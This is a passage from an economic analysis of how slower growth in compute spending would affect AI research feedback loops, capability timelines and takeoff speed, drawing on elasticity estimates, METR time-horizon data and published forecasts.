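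Benchmark results, however, improved much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk had treated AI's share of all computing as constant, but they suspect it grew. Nvidia's revenue rose from 1 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022.

Frontier developers spend a much larger share of their budgets on compute than the average research firm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest went to compute, the elasticity is closer to two thirds than to 0.2.

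The table shows what each value implies if the budget stays flat and cheaper chips let compute grow 1.4-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, so the table assumes that efficiency eventually grows as fast as effort.

| Elasticity of research with respect to compute | Yearly growth in research effort if staff keeps tripling | Years per tenfold rise in effective compute | Yearly growth in research effort if staff stays constant | Years per tenfold rise in effective compute |
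|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6× | 1.8 | 1.07× | 5.7 |
| 0.67 | 1.8× | 2.5 | 1.25× | 4.1 |

A flat budget would not pay for a staff that triples every year. Without automated researchers, progress would therefore eventually fall to between 15 and 20 per cent of its present pace, instead of the half or more that steady algorithmic gains would allow. The decline would be gradual because diminishing returns take time to slow improvement. The modest version of the third view therefore holds for a few years after spending levels off, but after that it too holds only if AI systems do much of the research.

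### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI took no more compute to run than today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands, so the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same.

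How much that would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ by measuring how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff towards compute as compute became relatively cheaper between 2014 and 2024. Each of its 27 observations covers one company in one year, with data on pay, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per researcher.

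In a second version, they counted experiments in units the size of the company's largest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period. If the relevant input is compute, they shifted spending toward it as it got cheaper, which suggests they could easily substitute it for other inputs. But if it is frontier-sized experiments, their share of spending grew even as they became more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't easily replace them.

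The next table applies these estimates to a thousandfold increase in researchers with no extra compute, assuming that compute starts at two thirds of research spending.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (main estimate) | About 170-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.89 (main version with compute prices calculated differently) | About 6-fold |
| Near 0 (frontier-sized experiments) | None |

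The value of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe the check's results as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that determines whether research effort has a ceiling. At that value, under the table's assumptions, effort could rise at most about 30-fold.

The near-zero estimate is also shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI's figures for the same year imply that OpenAI's other research used nine times as much compute as its final runs, although the two sources may define training differently. There isn't enough evidence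 to determine which version is right.

Even if frontier-sized experiments are necessary, a company with a flat budget could run as many each year as before, because the experiments would stop growing when training runs do. The near-zero estimate is therefore mainly evidence against an explosion driven by automated researchers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that algorithms can keep improving at an ordinary pace.

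Researchers can also learn from smaller tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the result of a full-sized run, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. A fixed reduction in test size raises that number only once, but it would keep rising if AI systems became steadily better at predicting full-sized results from smaller tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed because researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

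### Improvements that depend on scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who produced the threefold figure, estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions account for this gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move to a new basic design, made training only about eight times more efficient.

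That new design was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

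A second gain came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which showed that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer still training at the scale of a small experiment, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

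Under a flat budget, developers would keep the gains they already have, but old inventions would stop becoming more valuable each year. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of an unchanged Transformer design rises by 63 per cent a year, only because training compute grows about fourfold a year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, that efficiency would rise by about 12 per cent. Measured against another Transformer, the design doesn't improve at all. Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from growing compute, and estimates based on that record would be too optimistic about a period when compute doesn't grow.

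The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, and the training runs of 2023 used up to a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fit. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, though the two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in scaling is 25 per cent larger or smaller. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else after 2023, and it relies on other researchers' estimates of the effect of better data. It is good evidence that the most important invention of the 2010s depended on scale, but weaker evidence that the next major invention will too.

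### Whether scarcity would redirect research

Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing, so Cunningham and colleagues caution against reading too much into the historical pattern. Researchers could in principle have discovered designs that would produce superhuman AI but need far more compute than anyone has, but they had little reason to look for such designs and no way to test them. By the same logic, a lasting shortage of compute would lead them to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

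The pessimistic reply is that some algorithmic improvements may not help without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. In this formula, once the algorithms are good enough for the largest affordable run, better ones add nothing. Limits on compute could also make good ideas harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that would transform large models may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test.

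Universities and small companies have also had strong reasons to use less compute for years, yet progress at small scale appears to have been slow. This is evidence against a quick change of direction, but it isn't decisive, because the best-funded laboratories weren't trying to use less. A compute shortage would give thousands of their researchers, and perhaps many more automated ones, the same incentive at the same time.

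### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions in one model of the software feedback loop. The strength of the loop is the product of its links:

strength = (gain in algorithms per unit of research effort) × (research effort per index point) × (index points per unit gain in algorithms)

If the loop's strength is above 1, progress accelerates with no extra people or chips. The first link, from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The last, from efficiency to the Epoch Capabilities Index, is estimated at 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, which is about 15 per cent for each whole point.

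Their estimate of the actual figure comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025 together with the company's first coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

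4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to 7 per cent and the loop is already strong enough. If they improve only 2.1-fold, the threshold rises to 23 per cent. The 9 per cent is probably too high, because it uses engineers' impressions of their own productivity to measure all research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would imply 2 to 4 per cent per point. If people account for only a third of research effort and compute for the rest, even a true fourfold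 gain in people's productivity would raise total effort by just 3 per cent per point. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates the odds in another way. On a fixed stock of chips, a lasting acceleration requires AI to learn more research tasks and also to use less compute for each one. Otherwise, the tasks still done by people hold back progress, or the automated researchers have too few chips. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how quickly algorithms became more efficient. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli counts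 only the compute that runs automated researchers, so 49 per cent is probably too high if shortages of compute for experiments and training also matter.

### Bottlenecks and the help of revenue

The links in the loop can also weaken as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues list as causes shortages of human judgement, training data, and compute for experiments, training or running AI researchers. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, training would be only twice as efficient, so progress would speed up briefly and then slow.

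In one early example, METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains.

The strengths of loops that run side by side add up, so revenue can make up for the research loop's shortfall. At 9 per cent per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, while the index has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 8 per cent. If companies spent the extra money on training compute, it would add 0.08 × 6.5, or about 0.5, for a total slightly above 1. This overstates the economic loop's strength, because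 some customers would have come without better models and investors have paid for much of the compute. But it shows why the two loops are hard to separate. If revenue stopped rising with capability, the total would drop back to 0.6 and progress would gradually slow.

More money can speed up AI progress without strengthening the loop in which improvements lead to further improvements. In a simple model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), extra compute increases the gains from AI-assisted research but also uses up the easy improvements faster. The balance between these two effects determines whether improvements build on one another, and extra compute doesn't change it. A flat budget would then delay an acceleration but not prevent it, provided that a lack of experiments didn't stop good ideas from reaching the next model.

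### What laboratories report about AI-led research

AI is taking over research work very quickly, according to the laboratories' own figures for 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

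These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than what the laboratory discovers. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and at no cost, and people spent all their time on the rest, output would be 1 / 0.74 times as high, a rise of about 35 per cent. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, since AI may do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from less than 1 per cent of its research compute, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. The increase also means that AI coders now use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

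Evidence on the quality of the work is mixed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A large jump in useful research should eventually make models improve faster, and up to September the index was still rising at its usual 14 points a year. Better algorithms take months to reach a released model, so this is only weak evidence against a recent acceleration.

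The laboratories' reports lack the numbers that the calibration needs most. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of their recent models, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research budgets divide between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. No public estimate exists for the last share. The best test of whether compute limits research would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of compute would do little to slow the search for better algorithms.

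## What a slowdown would do to AI timelines

If compute limits research, slower growth in compute would delay advances in AI capabilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit estimate of the delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They calculate that AI would first reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2029 if the old trend continued, but in 2033 if OpenAI's spending follows the plans reported in September 2025.

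### From compute to time horizons

In this calculation, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. If C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and all growth rates are on a logarithmic scale,

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of C + growth of A)

The number 0.454 is an elasticity. Ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454).

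Whitfill and colleagues then assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. If the compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing in proportion to it. An estimate for OpenAI puts the proportion at about 0.95. If training and experiments also keep their shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate, and

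growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of research compute ≈ 0.89 × growth of research compute

When research compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, this formula gives a time horizon that doubles every seven months. METR measured the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025. If growth slows so that compute only doubles each year, the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, and the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

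OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons have each grown at a nearly constant percentage rate since 2018, which is the main evidence that the two rates are proportional. But staff numbers and revenue also rose over those years, so these trends alone can't show that compute caused the longer time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained most of the variation (an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit). Meta trained its Llama models on the same text, so the larger ones had less text relative to their size.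 Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It rests on only two model families. They inferred the Qwen time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama ones directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only the effect of training compute, so it offers no evidence that experiments drive algorithmic progress, which accounts for almost half of the growth in the formula.

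### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues used plans in which OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assume that compute growth after 2030 stays at the rate planned for 2029 to 2030, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its past rate. On these assumptions, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability four years later than it would without the slowdown, and with 80 per cent reliability seven years later.

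A slowdown delays later milestones more than earlier ones, because each doubling of the time horizon takes longer once the slowdown begins. The tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are shorter than those it completes half the time, so more doublings remain before it can complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. A slowdown therefore delays month-long tasks more at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent.

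The delays would be longer if extra compute helps less at larger scales, and shorter if it helps more. The largest Llama and Qwen models showed hints of diminishing returns, and a curve that flattens slightly fits the data better than a straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972. With that curve, the delay before AI can complete one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability is seven years instead of two.

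A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reached a similar result in a different way, by assuming that growth slows once developers have built 5-gigawatt data centres, which cost about $200 billion each. Between 2030 and 2032, models would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability, but not yet with 80 per cent.

### If AI's share of output stops rising

The same formula shows what would happen if AI spending could grow only as fast as the economy. If spending grows 5 per cent a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, compute grows

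1.05 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5 times a year

instead of fourfold. On a logarithmic scale this is

ln 1.47 / ln 4 ≈ 0.28

of the former rate. A time horizon that doubles every four months, as it has recently, would then double about every 14 months. One that doubles every seven months, as in the longer record, would take 25.

This assumes that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which research depends on both staff and experiments, with two thirds of the weight on staff. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 37. The table shows how much the result depends on algorithmic progress when compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year.

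| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Share of the former pace that remains | A 4-month doubling time becomes | A 7-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 62% | 6 months | 11 months |
| Slows, but staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year | 38% | 11 months | 18 months |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 28% | 14 months | 25 months |

Dates depend even more on which trend holds before the slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The next table starts from that estimate and assumes that compute growth drops to 1.5-fold at the beginning of 2029, with algorithmic progress slowing in proportion.

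| Length of task at 50% reliability | 4-month doubling, no slowdown | 4-month doubling, slowdown in 2029 | 7-month doubling, no slowdown | 7-month doubling, slowdown in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |
| Ten work-years | Late 2029 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 | End of 2040 |

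A slowdown in 2029 would delay AI's ability to do year-long tasks by about three and a half years on the slower trend, but would come too late to delay it on the faster one. People who disagree about whether a spending limit matters for timelines may therefore be disagreeing about how close AI already is to doing such tasks.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. The two ends of that range give forecast dates about 15 months apart at the present pace, but more than four years apart if each doubling takes 14 months. Dates for the longest tasks are the least reliable, because nobody has measured tasks that long. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much beyond one work-month, because by then AI may be doing much of the AI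 research itself.

### Progress has sped up without faster compute growth

Evidence since November 2025 fits the proportional model poorly. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling every three and a half months. Even a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. For compute alone to explain eightfold growth under the model, research compute would have had to grow about elevenfold a year, but OpenAI's has grown about fourfold.

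One explanation is that reasoning models gave developers a temporary boost. Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures sped up around when these models appeared in 2024, though perhaps only on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest. If so, the old link between compute and time horizons may return. That had not clearly happened by November 2026, when METR added much longer tasks to its tests and still found exponential growth in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

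The other explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The model excludes this by assumption, since its formula for algorithmic progress does not include automated researchers. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for this effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

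The proportional model would not easily produce that result. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, and training compute kept growing fourfold a year, experiment compute would have had to grow about 70-fold a year to double the pace of progress. Something besides experiment compute must also have contributed to better algorithms, and AI assistance is the obvious candidate.

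METR's finding seems to conflict with the public index, which was still rising at its usual pace in September. Part of the difference is that METR included models Anthropic had not released. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the released models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

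Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to score, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much. The evidence casts doubt on strict proportionality but isn't enough to support another formula.

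METR saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Even if METR is right, its finding is weak evidence about a slowdown in 2028 or later. AI assistance may have doubled Anthropic's pace only because its compute was also growing quickly.

### Higher spending plans

OpenAI's plans have also grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Their forecast used figures from an article in *The Information* whose headline put the company's computing bill at $350 billion. OpenAI's commitments are now about $750 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same years or costs.

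In the model, a plan with twice as much research compute makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long, slightly less than one doubling. Every later milestone would then arrive almost two years earlier if doublings take 25 months by that point, or about one year earlier if they take 14 months. Delays would still build up if compute levelled off at a higher level, and only continued growth would prevent that.

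### Benchmarks and real research

Some critics object that time horizons overstate how close AI is to doing real research. METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score, whereas research requires judgement. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations for its staff to use, but the staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do, and that the gap is widening.

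OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 per cent time horizon for real research was therefore about three hours or a little less, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks eight months earlier. But the agents were improving. In March they completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. By this comparison, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October in the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time.

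Such a gap matters more if compute growth is about to slow. If real research lags behind the benchmarks by a factor of four, closing the gap takes two doublings. That would take eight months at the present pace, but more than two years at 14 months per doubling.

### Is AI most likely to arrive before the slowdown?

Many people conclude from the compute trend that the next few years are unusually important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that developers are rapidly increasing compute by several orders of magnitude in a way that can't be repeated. In his view, this will either produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or be followed by much slower progress. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a similar argument in 2025, and *Slowdown After 2028* warns that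 if AI hasn't reached the crucial thresholds by about 2030, reaching them could take decades.

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI needs anywhere from today's effective compute to ten billion times as much, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the ten orders of magnitude in that range. Effective compute now grows about fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, so each year adds about 12 percentage points to the probability of having reached the threshold. Three more years at this pace bring that probability to 35 per cent. If growth then falls to 0.28 of its former rate, each year adds only about 3.3 percentage points, and the next ten years together add 33.

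The chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived already, drops from about 15 per cent in the last fast year to 5 per cent in the first slow one. Yet almost two thirds of the total probability lies after the slowdown begins. It is therefore consistent to believe that the next three years are the most likely individual years for transformative AI to arrive and that it will probably take longer than three years.

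The result depends heavily on the assumption that the effective compute needed for transformative AI could be quite close to today's level. If at least 10,000 times more is needed, transformative AI could not arrive before the slowdown, because three years of fast growth would multiply effective compute only about 3,400-fold. Nobody knows how much is needed, or whether a fixed amount is enough.

The drop is also smaller if algorithms keep improving even after compute stops growing. If effective compute still grows about fourfold a year on a flat budget, the yearly chance falls from 12 per cent to about 6 per cent instead of 3. If the main obstacle is a missing idea that someone could have at any time with modest resources, the chance may hardly depend on compute. In that case, the argument gives little reason to expect transformative AI this decade in particular.

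The slowdown might be temporary. Even if AI doesn't transform the economy, it could generate enough revenue to pay for a second period of rapid growth, or chip makers could find a much cheaper way to compute. If AI systems can already do most research when the money runs out, progress might never slow. This makes the years of rapid growth before then even more important, because they would determine whether AI reaches that point.

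The date of the slowdown is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends in compute and investment can continue until 2030, though they could end sooner if investors' mood changes. A slowdown could also start before money becomes scarce. Developers have been training each new model for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that this has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because later runs with newer chips and methods overtake them, and frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year when runs stop getting longer, unless developers added chips faster.

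### Slower compute growth in published forecasts

Forecasters usually date an AI milestone by estimating how much effective compute it requires and projecting when developers will have that much, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra's report used this method and gave a median date of 2050. Later models, including GATE, added the effect of AI on research. In all of these models, slower growth in compute delays the date when effective compute reaches the requirement.

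The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the same events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected progress to slow further, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

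The project's assumptions about compute are fairly pessimistic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which says it follows the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work, assumes that growth in the world's AI compute has fallen from 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Growth of 1.25-fold a year is slower than the 1.5-fold in the capped-share example. If a leading developer's compute grew no faster than 1.25-fold a year, a four-month doubling time would become about 25 months.

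Despite this, the project's dates moved earlier during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the present pace but almost two years after a slowdown to 14-month doublings.

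The project has since come to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each further doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. If it does, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do the longest tasks by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. The project now also estimates the requirement for an automated coder from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their engineers, its preferred method.

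METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate, whose plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is wide enough to shift the date considerably. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who broadly shares the project's concerns, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

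A limit on spending in 2028 or 2029 would come too late to affect the milestone if the new forecast is right. Otherwise, the pessimistic compute assumptions matter again, because any research ability AI still lacks at the end of 2028 would take much longer to develop than it would today.

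## What a slowdown would do to the speed of takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from one high capability milestone to a much higher one, or how fast the economy changes in response. When AI becomes able to do its own research doesn't determine how quickly it improves afterwards. A spending limit could delay takeoff, slow it once it has begun, or both.

### Capability and economic growth

Researchers usually measure capability takeoff as the time between two milestones. The AI Futures Project measures from the automated coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Economic takeoff is how quickly growth in output speeds up, for example from 3 per cent a year to the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

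Superintelligence could arrive years before economic takeoff. A laboratory might reach superintelligence with the chips it already has, but AI can't do much of the world's work without far more of them. If one AI worker needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly one H100, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 could run 15 million AI workers around the clock. They would work as many hours as about 60 million people with 40-hour weeks. Matching all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers would take about four and a half years if the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, but twelve years if it grew 1.4-fold. Better software would shorten both times by letting each chip run more workers, but a spending limit could still delay economic takeoff long after AI systems were capable of causing it.

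People also disagree about which kind of automation matters most for growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private research accounts for only about 10 per cent of productivity growth, while additional equipment and other capital account for half, so it expects AI to speed up growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* replies that automated AI research will more likely than not come first and lead to broad automation. A spending limit would slow the path Epoch AI expects more than the alternative, because automating ordinary jobs requires chips and equipment in proportion to the work.

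### Davidson's compute-centric model

Many current takeoff calculations follow the approach of Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In this model, AI improves continuously as developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. Takeoff is the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of all tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. It depends on two numbers:

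takeoff time = difficulty gap / speed of crossing it

The difficulty gap is how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson's median estimates were a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a speed of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take a little under three years. Crossing a gap of one order of magnitude at two a year would take six months, and crossing a gap of eight at half an order a year would take 16 years. Davidson expected significantly superhuman systems within a year of AI being able to do everything, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

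Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in under one year at about 15 per cent, and in under five years at about 60 per cent. One argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and a language model three times larger needs about ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20 per cent of human tasks, a tenfold increase might cross the whole gap. But brains and language models differ in so many ways that this shows only that a small gap is possible.

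Extra spending supplied 0.3 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper computing 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8. Because the model counts spending separately, it shows what a spending limit would do during takeoff.

| During takeoff | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross a gap of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's median estimates | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 0.6 | 5.8 |

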